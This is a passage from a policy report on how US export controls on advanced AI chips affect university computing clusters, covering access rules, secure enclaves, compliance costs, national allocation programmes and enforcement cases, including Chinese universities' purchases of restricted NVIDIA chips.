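Users accept a set of rules before running anything. Purdue's users must follow the EAR's general prohibitions and finish their training first. The University of Florida's *Policies* ban cryptocurrency mining and any large language model developed, operated or hosted by an organisation that is in, or controlled by, China, Russia or one of five other countries. The ban appears to cover a Chinese open-weight model that a student downloads and runs entirely on HiPerGator, although no data would go to China. It would be hard to enforce from the scheduler's records, because a job running a Chinese model can look the same there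 as one running an American model.

Researchers also have to judge their own work. The University of Florida's *Export Compliance* page has a checklist for deciding whether an export needs a licence. It also warns researchers not to "self-blind", which means avoiding information because it might endanger the project. That is good advice, but parts of the checklist are very old. It uses MTOPS, a measure of computing speed that BIS replaced in 2006, to describe the licence exception for computers, so a researcher who relied on it would not learn about TPP.

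### Classifying the project

The grants office often sees the first sign that a project is controlled, because it reads the contract. At the University of Alaska Fairbanks, its staff check calls for proposals, draft agreements and awards for mentions of the EAR or ITAR and for limits on publishing the results. At the University of Florida, the research compliance office then decides with the professor whether either set of rules applies, according to the university's *Processing and Securing Research Data*.

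The grants office never hears of a student's side project on free GPU-hours, because the project has no contract. It also never sees a design file that a friend at a chip company emails to a professor. In these cases the university depends on the researcher to ask.

Universities can also screen too broadly. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln lists "critical and emerging technologies" that may bring a project under extra federal policy. The list includes artificial intelligence and the use of "computer clusters or supercomputers", which covers every AI job on a campus cluster. Nebraska asks further questions to narrow this down, but one is whether the researcher works with international collaborators, and many do.

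If the project is controlled, the export office draws up a technology control plan, a document that sets out who may see the controlled material and how the group will protect it. Under the University of Florida's *Procedures for Regulated Data on HiPerGator-RV*, the plan lists every participant and the computers and laboratory equipment the project will use, and it describes what will happen to the project's data. Each participant signs the plan and takes two courses on export controls, plus training on the secure system. The review can take several weeks and sometimes months.

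The export office can use the list of participants to compare each person's nationality with the classification of the data, which the computing office normally has no reason to do. But the list is only reliable if the group keeps it up to date. A new student who hasn't been added to it can learn an export-controlled furnace temperature by talking to a colleague, without ever logging in.

### A ban or a separate area?

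The simplest approach is to keep controlled data off the general cluster. The University of Arizona's *Acceptable Use* policy bars all data controlled under the EAR or ITAR, along with health and student records. Arizona explains that it employs foreign analysts with root access, who can open every file on the system. The University of New Mexico's *Export control* page allows people to install export-controlled software only with written approval or a written exception from the export office, but the university bans controlled government information from its clusters.

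Banning controlled files from the cluster costs little and lets the university hire administrators of any nationality. But the ban works only if users recognise controlled files, and on many clusters they can also install programs in their own folders without asking staff. A ban also doesn't give the Ohio laboratory anywhere to fine-tune a model on the engine maker's casting records. If the university offers no alternative, the records may end up on a server under somebody's desk, less protected than on the cluster.

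Other universities keep the general cluster open and add a secure area for controlled work. Florida has HiPerGator-RV. Purdue has a separate cluster called EXRC, and the university's *EXRC Access Request Process* sets out a uniform procedure for applying to use it. UC Riverside's secure area, described in *UCR Data Security Plans (DSP) and High-Compliance Research*, runs inside Google Cloud.

On HiPerGator-RV, researchers work in virtual machines, simulated computers that run separately from one another on shared hardware. The virtual machines generally have no internet access, so the engine project couldn't download a missing software package halfway through a job. The University of Florida compares the system to a bank vault in which customers have privacy from each other and from the staff.

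The University of Florida's *Regulated Data at UFIT Research Computing* allows patient records and human genome data on the university's general cluster, but assigns export-controlled data to HiPerGator-RV "in most cases". For regulated projects on the general cluster, the university admits only people who are on the project's participant list and have signed its rules of behaviour. Users must still put the data in the right folder themselves.

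### What the security standards ask of a shared machine

NIST SP 800-171 is a set of security requirements from the National Institute of Standards and Technology for organisations that hold controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is government information that isn't classified but still needs protection. The Defense Department uses the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme to check that its contractors meet such requirements.

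CASC's *NIST SP 800-171* (2025), a guide from a coalition of academic computing centres, explains what complying with the standard involves for a university. Revision 3 of the standard, from 2024, cut the number of requirements from revision 2's 110 to 97 but raised the number of points to assess from 320 to 390, so it isn't clearly easier to meet. The Defense Department uses revision 2. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) asks for revision 3 for its controlled genomic data but accepts revision 2.

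The university first defines a boundary around everything that stores, processes or transmits the protected information. On an ordinary cluster this would include the login nodes, the shared storage, much of the network and the people who administer them, since a single job can involve all of these. The university then records how it complies with each requirement, or when it will. The first requirement in UNT System's *NIST 800-171 Rev 2 Standards* (2025) is to limit access to authorised users. Others cover encryption, monitoring and control of configuration changes.

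Configuration control is hard to apply to a cluster where hundreds of people install their own research software. It's much easier to apply to a small system with a fixed set of programs, and CASC reports that most institutions set up a separate environment for CUI. CASC estimates that building one on campus takes at least a year. Purdue also draws on two newer NIST documents written for high-performance computing, SP 800-223 and interim guidance in SP 800-234.

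Agencies differ in how much proof they require. The NIH currently accepts a plan with dates for adding missing protections. The Defense Department has universities report their own compliance score, and an inaccurate score can lead to a lawsuit under the False Claims Act. Its CMMC program adds certification by an outside assessor every three years, starting in 2026.

Neither standard specifies which nationalities may see an export-controlled file. A university could pass a CMMC assessment and still make an unlicensed deemed export by authorising a postdoc whose nationality required a licence, because the assessor checks that only authorised people have access. Export-controlled information also isn't always CUI. If the engine maker produced the casting records for its own civilian business, they are controlled under the EAR but aren't CUI. The government therefore doesn't require NIST SP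 800-171 for them, though a secure area is still a sensible place to keep them.

### Wichita State's export-compliant servers

Wichita State University in Kansas restricts access to two servers, each with four H200 GPUs. An applicant must already have an account on BeoShock, the university's general cluster. According to the university's February 2026 article *Export Compliance Computing*, the department chair approves the request first, followed by the export control officer. The applicant then completes two online courses, and the cluster's administrators give the applicant access to the queue.

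An older version of Wichita State University's request form mentioned only US citizens and green card holders. The newer form, *Export Compliance Computing (HPC)*, also admits international staff and students, who must first meet with the export office so it can confirm that they will only run workloads and won't receive source code, firmware details or system-level documentation.

This is the right legal test for the chips, and almost any student who only submits jobs would pass it, so the hardware alone can't justify a rule that admits only citizens and green card holders. Such a rule would make more sense if the servers also held controlled files, and the form does warn users about mishandling controlled information. Wichita State would do better to ask about GPU use and access to controlled files separately, because a student from India who wants to train a crop model needs the GPUs but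 not the files.

The export officer sees an application, training certificates and proof of status. Neither the form nor the article provides for a later check on what the user runs.

### What can staff see once a job is running?

UC Merced requires users to submit computing jobs through the Slurm scheduler and ends heavy programs started on the login nodes, so nearly all heavy computing leaves a record. Purdue's staff collect logs from the login nodes, the scheduler and the management systems, and look for unusual activity.

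The table shows what an operator of an ordinary cluster can usually learn.

| Question | What staff can see | What they usually can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the job? | The account and the internet address it logged in from | Whether the account holder was at the keyboard |
| How much computing did it use? | The type and number of chips, and the hours | Whether several accounts are working on one larger project |
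| What software did it run? | The program's name and any central software it loaded | What the user's own code does |
| What data did it use? | Folder names and file sizes | What the files contain, unless someone opens them |
| What was it for? | The description in the application for computing time | Whether this job matches the description |
| Who received the output? | Possibly the size and destination of a transfer | Who used the file afterwards |

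These records are useful for detecting a stolen account that suddenly starts mining cryptocurrency, because its pattern of use changes. They are much less useful for detecting a legitimate user who trains a model they shouldn't, because that job has a valid account, a sponsor and a normal number of GPUs.

Administrators with root access could go further and read the user's files. They might find a folder of missile drawings that way, but they can't tell what a model does from its weights without running it. Few researchers would accept routine searches of their unpublished work. Florida promises users of its secure area privacy from staff, which rules out much of this searching. The university has to rely on the control plan to know what data and people are involved, and on the lack of internet access to keep the results inside.

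### Closing the account

Purdue ends access to a research allocation after 365 days without activity. Florida removes an account and deletes its data after the same period, or earlier if the user's Florida login expires. Both universities close teaching accounts after the course ends.

An inactivity limit removes unused accounts, but not the account of a former student who still logs in every week from a new job. Brigham Young ends a user's eligibility when the user graduates or leaves, or when the collaboration ends. The computing office can learn from student and staff records when someone graduates or resigns, but often only the sponsor knows when a collaboration has ended. Sponsors have little reason to remember an account they don't pay for.

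Controlled data can also remain after a project ends. At the University of Florida, the project's data manager is supposed to remove the data and then ask staff to delete the folders. If nobody renews the project's storage, the university treats the project as abandoned, tries to reach the professor and then applies its usual rules for deleting data.

### National allocation programmes

A group that needs more computing than its campus can offer may apply to a national programme. ACCESS, which the National Science Foundation (NSF) funds, allocates time on machines at universities across the United States. The project leader must be a researcher or educator, at graduate student level or above, who is based in the country. The leader can add foreign colleagues but must play a substantive part in the work and "may not simply serve as a proxy for a foreign researcher".

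The rules became stricter after an NSF notice in July 2025. Every user now needs an institutional email address that matches their stated affiliation, according to ACCESS's *Important update* to researchers (September 2025). One mismatched address can block all further requests for a project. Users also must not be associated with state sponsors of terrorism, or with organisations that are on the Entity List or two Defense Department lists, or covered by a 2021 executive order on Chinese companies. ACCESS closes accounts that break these conditions. The restrictions on associations go further than export law, since a foreign university can be on a Defense Department list without being on the Entity List.

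ACCESS doesn't define "associated" precisely. It says the restrictions apply to affiliations with international entities, so an Iranian postdoc employed in Ohio should be eligible, while a visiting scholar whose salary comes from a listed university should not.

Project leaders do much of the checking. ACCESS's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) requires them to vet everyone on the project, confirm that no research security ban applies to any member, and remove people who no longer need access. Users must give correct information about their identity and employer, work out which export rules apply to them, and accept the policy again every 12 months. ACCESS supports only work intended for publication, which excludes most proprietary projects.

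The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot has a tighter rule on affiliation. According to *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025), every user must work through an eligible organisation physically based in the United States. Citizenship doesn't matter unless a particular machine has its own rule, as at some restricted federal facilities. Applicants name every team member, including students, and declare any export-controlled code. Reviewers therefore see the project's purpose and whole team before it starts, which is more than many campus computing offices see.

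These rules may change as the programme grows. In September 2026 the San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026) announced a five-year, $35 million NSF award to set up and run a NAIRR operations centre with TACC.

For now, the Ohio student can use either programme because they work through an American university. The co-author in Shanghai could join an ACCESS project if their university isn't on any of the lists and the machine's operator has no stricter rule. The NAIRR pilot's rules wouldn't allow the co-author to use its resources through the Shanghai post. The student could still run the co-author's experiments and email the results, and neither programme's computing records would necessarily show it.

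## What does compliance cost universities?

No published survey isolates what the AI chip controls cost universities. The best figures cover either disclosure rules unrelated to chips or all federal research rules together. The extra cost of the AI controls is probably small for now, because most cluster users need no licence and universities would need most of the same staff and systems anyway. Small universities pay more per research dollar because an export officer costs about the same on any campus.

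### What the surveys measured

In 2022 COGR, an association of more than 200 research universities and institutes, asked members what new disclosure rules would cost them. Researchers who apply for federal grants must list their other funding, jobs and affiliations, so that agencies can spot undeclared foreign ties. *Research Security and the Cost of Compliance* (2022) draws on complete answers from 26 institutions, ten from a trial group and 16 that volunteered later. The institutions added what they had already spent to what they expected to spend in the 2022–23 fiscal year.

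| Average cost in the first year | 22 institutions with $100 million or more in federal research | 4 smaller institutions |
|---|---|---|
| New hires | $140,160 | $47,083 |
| Existing staff moved from other work | $91,243 | $33,250 |
| IT | $147,050 | $12,500 |
| Preparation, training and other costs | $65,555 | $7,369 |
| Total | $444,008 | $100,202 |
| Cost per $1,000 of federal research | $0.98 | $2.78 |

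A few high spenders raise the average for the larger institutions, whose median was about $269,000. COGR campaigns to reduce these costs, its survey respondents were volunteers, and four small institutions are too few to generalise from. The survey doesn't measure the cost of complying with export controls, and five of the 26 institutions did no export-controlled research.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, looked at export control separately in *Export Controls* (2020). GAO staff visited nine universities, interviewed about 80 officials and held focus groups with 44 faculty members. They compared each university's practices with government guidelines but didn't add up spending or check that the universities did what their officials described.

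Officials at eight of the nine universities told GAO that they had enough resources for export compliance. This weakens the claim that the rules overwhelm universities, but the visits took place before the AI chip controls, and nine universities can't represent the whole sector. The seven with the most research spending largely met the guidelines, while the other two had more gaps. The smallest, which spent less than $30 million a year on research, had no export control officer, though it had previously employed one.

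GAO also found that BIS reviewed 680 licence applications from American universities between 2014 and 2018, or about 136 a year. Only 42 were for electronics, and BIS denied eight of the 680. With so few applications, universities probably spend much more time establishing that they don't need a licence than applying for one.

The most quoted figure combines export control with other regulatory and administrative work. *NASEM Calls for Simplified Federal Research Regulations and Policies* (2025), a summary by FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, says researchers spend more than 40% of their federally funded research time on such work. The report it summarises, the National Academies' *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies* (2025), also covers grant applications, human subjects and biological agents. Figures like this usually come from surveys by the Federal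 Demonstration Partnership, an association of federal agencies and universities, in which researchers estimate their own time. The figure can't be used to estimate the cost of export control, because a psychologist who has never handled a controlled item can still spend 40% of their federally funded research time on paperwork.

### What the associations told BIS

In 2024 the universities' complaints were mild. In its comments on new controls on quantum items and advanced chip manufacturing, COGR (2024) thanked BIS for trying to limit the burden on member institutions. It objected to the possibility of a special deemed export policy for quantum technology and asked BIS to preserve the fundamental research exclusion, but didn't estimate any costs.

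The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 drew a much stronger response. Under the rule, a company is subject to Entity List restrictions if listed organisations own at least 50% of it, even if the company itself isn't listed. Owners on some other government lists also count. BIS wanted to stop listed organisations from buying through subsidiaries.

Suppose the Ohio laboratory wants to send an ordinary sensor to a start-up in Shenzhen. The start-up isn't listed, but a parent company owns half of it. A listed company owns 35% of the parent and a listed university owns 15%. Together they own 50%, so the parent is restricted. The start-up is restricted too because the parent owns half of it, even though the two listed owners' combined stake in the start-up is only 25%. Kharon, a firm that sells risk data, explains that the calculation starts again at each level of ownership.

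To find this out, the export officer in Ohio would need shareholder records for both companies. If the officer knew that a listed organisation owned part of the start-up but couldn't determine how much, the university would have to get a licence or abandon the shipment.

COGR, AAU and APLU (2025), three associations that represent most large American research universities, told BIS that investigating who owns a partner is well outside what academic compliance offices normally do. Checking a name against the government's combined screening list would no longer be enough. BIS hadn't defined adequate checking, and it didn't have to publish its decisions about particular companies, so 50 universities might each investigate the same partner. A university could also be liable for a good-faith mistake. The associations expected many universities to turn down collaborations whose ownership they couldn't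 verify.

They asked BIS to say what counts as an adequate check, publish its decisions in a searchable database and protect universities that check in good faith. They also wanted transitional relief for existing partnerships, a narrower duty to investigate, and training with university examples.

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the rule, it estimated that a year's suspension would save 245 licence applications across all exporters. At its estimate of 29.7 minutes per form, that is about 121 hours of work. The associations thought BIS was underestimating the number of applications, because universities that weren't sure would apply as a precaution. A bigger omission is the time universities spend tracing owners before they fill in a form. If 116 large universities each spent 100 hours a year on this, the total would be 11,600 hours, even if none of them applied for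 a licence.

BIS first suspended the Affiliates Rule in November 2025, after trade talks with China, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. The rule will then return unless BIS acts again. BIS did not consider the public comments when it issued either suspension, so the associations' six requests are still pending.

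Universities still have to check some ownership in the meantime. A university is not allowed to ship to an unlisted subsidiary that is acting as a front for its listed parent. Under the remote access rule, a university in Munich that sells large amounts of computing power also has to find out who owns its customers.

### Fixed costs and costs per project

A university needs an export officer, screening software and training whether it has two controlled projects or 50. The National Academies point out that a company can usually concentrate on a few technologies, while a university may need to know the rules for lasers, pathogens and satellites. It has to follow separate licensing procedures for the EAR, the ITAR and sanctions. If the university accepts controlled data, it may also have to pay for a secure computing area or laboratory alterations.

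Each controlled project takes staff time, because someone has to read the contract, classify the data, write the control plan and later check that the group is following it. An official at one university told GAO that the university audits timecards to see whether foreign staff have started charging hours to controlled projects.

Delays are harder to estimate in money. According to the National Academies, export licences can take weeks or months because agencies handle applications in the order they arrive, so low-risk projects get no priority. A sanctions licence can take up to a year. Hiring can also slow down, because a university that sponsors a foreign postdoc for an H-1B work visa has to confirm on the petition that the job needs no export licence. Checking this can involve human resources, the international office, the grants office, compliance staff and the professor, and the answer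 may no longer hold if the postdoc changes projects.

Small universities spread the fixed costs over less research. In COGR's survey, they paid 2.8 times as much per research dollar as the larger ones. Only one of the four small universities reported any IT spending, and COGR suggests that the others may have been doing the work by hand.

Federal grants cover only part of the cost of compliance. Universities recover general costs through overhead, a percentage added to a grant's direct costs, but the government caps the administrative part at 26%. A university already at the cap recovers none of the cost of hiring another export officer. The National Academies' workshop record *Assessing Research Security Efforts in Higher Education* (2025) cites data from the Council on Governmental Relations (COGR) showing that actual overhead at institutions with less than $50 million in federal grants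 is 76%. The average negotiated rate is 53.3%.

### An illustrative budget

Suppose the Ohio university does $150 million of research a year, has 20 controlled projects, checks 400 visitors and guest account holders a year, and pays $75 an hour for staff time. The other prices, hours and AI shares below are also assumptions, chosen to show how the costs add up.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year | Part due to AI chip controls |
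|---|---|---|---|
| Export control staff | Two people at $130,000 each, with benefits | $260,000 | $32,500 |
| Screening software | One campus licence | $25,000 | $0 |
| Outside legal advice | Fixed annual budget | $30,000 | $10,000 |
| Secure computing area | $600,000, spread over five years | $120,000 | $0 |
| Administrator for the secure area | One person, with benefits | $150,000 | $0 |
| Project reviews | 20 projects at 60 hours each | $90,000 | $0 |
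| Visitor and guest checks | 400 people at half an hour each | $15,000 | $7,500 |
| Delayed hires | Four, each costing the project $10,000 | $40,000 | $0 |
| Total | | $730,000 | $50,000 |

The first five rows are fixed costs and make up 80% of the total. The whole budget comes to $4.87 per $1,000 of research, and the AI controls account for about 7% of it. That 7% is mostly a quarter of one export officer's time, spent tracking rule changes and answering questions about GPUs.

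A college with a tenth of the research, projects and visitors would not buy the same staff and systems, which would cost it about $40 per $1,000 of research spending. It might instead employ a half-time export officer, refuse all controlled projects and do without a secure area. With the same software and legal budget, and no delayed hires, it would spend about $121,500, or $8.10 per $1,000, which is still two-thirds more than the larger university's rate. It would also have to turn down the engine maker's contract.

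The AI share could rise quickly if Congress passed the House's version of the Remote Access Security Act and BIS applied it to individual users. The university might then have to review every foreign account holder. Reviewing 1,000 accounts at one hour each would cost $75,000 a year, more than everything in the AI column today. Any licence applications would add to that cost.

### How much of this would universities owe anyway?

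Universities would still have most of their export compliance costs if BIS repealed the AI chip controls. They would still need export officers for missile drawings and pathogen samples, and they would still have to screen foreign partners against the Entity List. AAU's *Securing University Research Against Foreign Threats* (2025) describes export officers, staff training and screening software for visitors, shipping and purchasing as things universities already have. AAU lists these to argue that Congress should let existing measures work before adding more, but the list also supports the view that the AI controls use a system universities had already paid for.

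Security spending also overlaps with other requirements. *Cautious Optimism on OSTP Research Cybersecurity Requirements*, from EDUCAUSE, an association for university technology staff, describes White House guidelines of July 2024 that require universities to certify a cybersecurity programme. Defence contracts and genomic data have their own security standards. A secure area built for defence contracts can also hold a sponsor's chip designs, so attributing its full cost to the AI controls would be misleading.

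Still, an existing office has limited time. In COGR's survey, 22 of the 26 institutions gave existing staff substantial new duties, and those staff had to drop or delay other work. In a poll published by the National Academies, one institution called staffing "our number one issue and challenge". If an export officer spends a week working out whether the November 2026 rule applies to a guest account, the university pays nothing extra, but a professor's contract may be delayed by a week.

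### What data would settle the cost of the AI controls?

The most useful evidence would be time records from export control and research computing offices, starting before October 2022 and continuing past November 2026. Staff would need to record which rule prompted each review, so that time spent on an H100 purchase could be counted under the AI controls and time spent on a radar manual under the ITAR. The records would also need to include reviews that found no licence was needed, since these probably make up most of the work.

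Researchers could then compare universities that own controlled GPUs with similar universities that don't. They would have to adjust for growth, because a university that buys 200 H100s is probably also hiring more people and signing more contracts. They should also count only the spending that the chip rules caused, leaving out secure systems that the university was building anyway.

BIS could publish annual counts of university licence applications by ECCN, with processing times. GAO's count of 42 electronics applications covers the whole category and ends in 2018. A count for 3A090, 4A090 and the related technology would show how often the chip rules lead universities to apply for a licence. To measure delays, universities could record when each foreign hire was ready to start, when the export office cleared them and whether another step, such as the visa itself, would have delayed them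 anyway.

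## How are the rules enforced, and where are the gaps?

BIS doesn't appear to have penalised any US university over AI chips or access to a cluster. The university cases made public involve fruit flies, animal pathogens, an atmospheric instrument and drone research. Meanwhile, Chinese universities on the Entity List buy controlled NVIDIA chips from local dealers and post the purchase records online. BIS can read those records, but the dealers are in China, and BIS has only about 300 enforcement positions to cover every controlled product worldwide.

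### How does a violation come to light?

Suppose the university in Ohio finds in an audit that the co-author in Shanghai has copied a chip maker's confidential design file from a shared folder. The copying was an export to China, and the university had no licence for it. It is usually best for the university to block the account, check for other copied files and report itself to BIS. It sends a short notice first and a full explanation later, normally within 180 days. BIS may then close the case, send a warning letter or propose charges, which usually end in a settlement.

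BIS also gets tips through an online portal and a telephone hotline. Its officers conduct end-use checks, visiting foreign recipients to see whether items are where they should be. If agents suspect that someone broke the rules on purpose, they can open a criminal investigation.

In 2025, the maximum civil fine under the EAR was $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. The dollar figure rises with inflation. A wilful violation is a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. BIS can also issue a denial order, which bars the offender from exporting. Many research universities would probably prefer a fine, because a denial order could stop them from sending samples and instruments to partners abroad. *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that pending bills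 could raise the fines.

Failing to report a violation can increase the penalty. Cadence, a chip design company, supplied about $45 million of controlled hardware, software and technology to China's National University of Defense Technology, which is on the Entity List and was using the alias Central South CAD Center. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$140 Million Penalty for Illegal Exports* (2025), the Justice Department treated Cadence's failure to disclose this voluntarily as an aggravating factor.

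### Which universities have been penalised?

| University | Year | What happened | Rules | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | 2008 | Professor J. Reece Roth shared Air Force drone data with Chinese and Iranian students | ITAR | Four years in prison for Roth; no charges against the university |
| Massachusetts Lowell | 2013 | Sent atmospheric equipment to Pakistan's space agency | EAR, Entity List | $100,000 fine, suspended |
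| Princeton | 2021 | Made 37 unlicensed exports of animal pathogen strains | EAR, chemical and biological controls | $54,000 fine and two audits |
| Indiana | 2024 | Sent modified fruit flies to 16 countries | EAR, chemical and biological controls | No fine; training and a suspended denial order |

Roth's case is the closest to what could go wrong on a campus cluster. He was working on plasma devices to control drone flight and let two foreign graduate students see the project's technical data on an American campus. He also took project files on a trip to China. The university's export officer had warned him that the project was controlled, which helped prosecutors prove that he acted wilfully. A professor who puts a defence sponsor's drawings in a shared project folder after a similar warning would run much the same risk.

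The Lowell equipment was EAR99 and needed a licence only because the Pakistani agency was on the Entity List. A university that checks a guest's nationality but not the guest's employer could make the same mistake with unpublished software.

Princeton had reported its own shipments. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Penalty, Audit Requirement Imposed on University for Unlicensed Exports* describes one internal audit and one by an outside consultant. The fine averaged about $1,460 per export, and the audits may well have cost Princeton more than the fine.

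Indiana's flies carried a gene for one part of ricin, a controlled toxin, and posed no danger to the public. According to JD Supra's *BIS Announces Settlement Agreement*, the shipments were worth less than $600 in total. The fixed maximum fine at the time was $364,992 per violation, so 42 violations could in theory have cost the university $15.3 million. BIS says in *BIS Settles Alleged Export Control Violations with Indiana University* (2024) that it imposed no fine because of the university's disclosure and cooperation. Indiana had to train its administrators and give two talks about the case, one to export officers from other universities.

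BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 lists 65 criminal convictions and 53 administrative actions, apart from two sentencings that a court sealed. No university is among the defendants, and no later case against a US university over AI chips appears to be public. BIS also sent 455 warning letters that year. It doesn't normally publish these, so a university could have received one about its cluster without outsiders knowing.

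This record is partly explained by the fact that ordinary use of a campus cluster needs no export licence, even when the user logs in from Shanghai, so BIS rarely has a violation to find.

### Chinese universities that buy controlled chips

Chinese public institutions publish many of their tenders and contract awards. Since 2024, Reuters has used these records to follow controlled chips to universities.

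The first of these reports, in April 2024, found that ten Chinese entities had bought servers with restricted NVIDIA chips after BIS tightened its rules in November 2023, according to TechNode's *Super Micro, Dell and Gigabyte suspected of illegally exporting advanced Nvidia chips* (2024). The 11 sellers were little-known Chinese retailers. NVIDIA replied that the products were widely available before the restrictions and that the tenders didn't show any partner breaking the rules, according to Reuters' *Tech war*. Reuters also reported that Super Micro said the servers were older or general-purpose models and the sellers weren't known customers, and that Dell had found no evidence of shipping the restricted configurations.

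H200s in China can't be explained as old stock, as A100s reasonably could in 2024, because NVIDIA started shipping H200s only after the 2023 rules took effect. By December 2025, Reuters' *How Chinese entities are already using Nvidia's powerful H200 AI chips* had found H200s in a review of more than 100 tenders and academic papers. A professor at Beijing Jiaotong University advertised a laboratory with eight of them. The Chinese air force's medical university issued a tender for another eight, to train language models for medicine and biosurveillance.

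Baptista (2026) reported for Reuters in March that four Chinese universities had bought Super Micro servers containing restricted chips over the previous year. Two belong to the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities with close ties to the military. Super Micro declined to comment, and NVIDIA said it was working with customers and the government on compliance.

The most detailed report, *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026), came out in November and reviewed 26 procurement and corporate records from that year. The table lists the main university purchases from the two 2026 reports.

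| University | Date of purchase or notice | Chips bought | Price in yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbin Institute of Technology | July 2025 | 8 A100 | Not reported |
| Beihang University | March 2026 | 4 A100 | Not reported |
| Beihang University | April 2026 | 4 A800 | 489,000 |
| Wuhan University of Technology | June 2026 | 1 H100 | 355,000 |
| Wuhan University of Technology | 2026 | 4 A100 | 344,000 |
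| Shenzhen University | September 2026 | 3 H100 | 769,800 |
| Northwestern Polytechnical University | October 2026 | 2 H200 | 874,700 |

Northwestern Polytechnical, in Xi'an, researches military aircraft, missiles and satellites. The Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in 2001 and in 2019 adopted a policy of refusing most licences for it. Its management school bought the two H200s from a local company, Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology, for about $61,500 each. The university, NVIDIA and BIS did not respond to Reuters. A week later, CNN reported that at least six blacklisted universities had bought restricted chips in recent years, according to Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026).

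These quantities are small. The chips in the table have a combined TPP of about 195,000, the same as a dozen H100s and only a little more than the Ohio student used for the protein-folding job. But the table covers only purchases that somebody published and a journalist found. An institution that wanted to hide a military project is unlikely to publish its purchases, so the real total could be far higher.

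Some universities rent chips instead of buying them. Baptista found five contracts under which Northwestern Polytechnical rented computing power from Chinese companies in 2026. Two of them gave its cybersecurity school seven months' access to servers with eight H200s each, to fine-tune AI models and train them by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards). One of these two contracts cost 441,700 yuan. If that paid for a single server running nonstop, the price was about 11 yuan, or $1.50, per chip-hour. A supplier to the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences quoted 10 yuan an hour for an H800. Given these prices, the controls don't seem to have made small amounts of computing power scarce.

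The records name a buyer, a local seller and usually a chip, but they rarely show where the chip came from or where a rented server is. Chinese law requires the purchasing agency to check that a supplier can deliver before it signs a contract. This makes most of the sales credible but doesn't prove that the goods arrived.

H200s can in principle be imported under licence, because BIS has considered sales to China case by case since January 2026. But that policy didn't lift the restrictions on Entity List organisations, and it requires safeguards against those organisations using the chips remotely. A licensed buyer who passed two H200s to Northwestern Polytechnical without a further licence would be making an illegal in-country transfer. According to Reuters, the case-by-case policy doesn't cover the A100, A800, H100 or H800.

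Smugglers move far more chips than these universities buy. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. Super Micro says it was the victim. In October, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026), agents arrested the owner of a California technology company over another $300 million of servers. Universities that buy two or three chips at a time probably account for a tiny share of a market that mainly serves companies.

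### The gap over foreign subsidiaries

In November 2023, BIS began requiring a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a company headquartered in China, wherever the company took delivery. The requirement was in § 744.23 of the EAR, among the controls on end users. For the most powerful chips, the AI Diffusion Rule moved it into § 742.6 in January 2025 and merged it with a new worldwide licence requirement. Four months later, BIS announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

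Exporters then had to guess whether BIS had also stopped enforcing the older requirement. Suppose a dealer in Kuala Lumpur had an order for H100s from Xiamen University's Malaysian campus in autumn 2025. The dealer could have read the announcement to mean that chips for Malaysia no longer needed a licence, and overlooked the buyer's parent university in China.

BIS confirmed in guidance on 31 May 2026 that the requirement still applied because it was older than the AI Diffusion Rule. Crowell & Moring advised companies that might have violated the requirement before then to consider disclosing it. BIS let data centres keep using and servicing the chips they already had.

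Officials deny there was ever a gap, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). They have a good legal argument, since the requirement always remained in the text of the regulation. But a rule doesn't restrain exporters much if they believe BIS has suspended it, and BIS left them in doubt for a year.

Nobody has published a reliable count of the chips Chinese firms bought through the loophole. *The U.S. is closing a loophole that let Chinese firms buy Nvidia* (Tolomia, 2026) repeats an estimate of hundreds of thousands from one unnamed person in the chip supply chain. NVIDIA said the guidance changed nothing for it because the Commerce Department had already told it about the requirement in a letter. If that is true, the chips more likely reached Chinese firms through server makers and resellers than through direct sales by NVIDIA.

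Chip factories such as TSMC in Taiwan no longer have to make extra checks that a customer ordering advanced chips isn't a front for a Chinese company. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, pointed out that the guidance didn't fix this problem.

### What has Congress investigated?

The House committee on China has investigated American universities three times over their ties to China. *House Proposes Banning Federal Funds for Researchers with 'Hostile' Foreign Ties* (Zhang, 2025) lists the subjects as Pentagon-funded work with Chinese partners, joint institutes linked to the Chinese military, and federal money for Chinese graduate students. The committee does not appear to have alleged in any of these investigations that anyone misused a university's computing power.

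John Moolenaar, the committee's chair, used the findings to argue for the SAFE Research Act. The bill would bar researchers affiliated with a "hostile foreign entity" from federal funding until five years after the affiliation ends. The House added it to its defence bill for 2026, but the Senate's version left it out.

Some universities responded by ending partnerships. Georgia Tech announced in September 2024 that it would leave its joint institute in Shenzhen because its partner, Tianjin University, was on the Entity List. The University of Michigan ended its joint institute with Shanghai Jiao Tong University in January 2025 after a letter from Moolenaar.

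Two university associations, the AAU and APLU, opposed the bill. They wrote that existing disclosure rules "are working" and that the bill's definitions would force universities to cut ties with many foreign institutions. They added that Americans benefit from joint work with China in fields such as global health. The Asian American Scholar Forum warned of biased enforcement against scientists of Chinese descent.

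The investigations are a reason to check partners more carefully. They don't do much to justify new limits on campus computing, because a joint institute can transfer know-how through lectures and visits without anyone using an American cluster.

### Does BIS have enough people?

Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and that officials had more cases and leads than they could handle (*FY27 BIS Budget*). Kessler was asking for money at the time, but the workload figures support the complaint.

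| | 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
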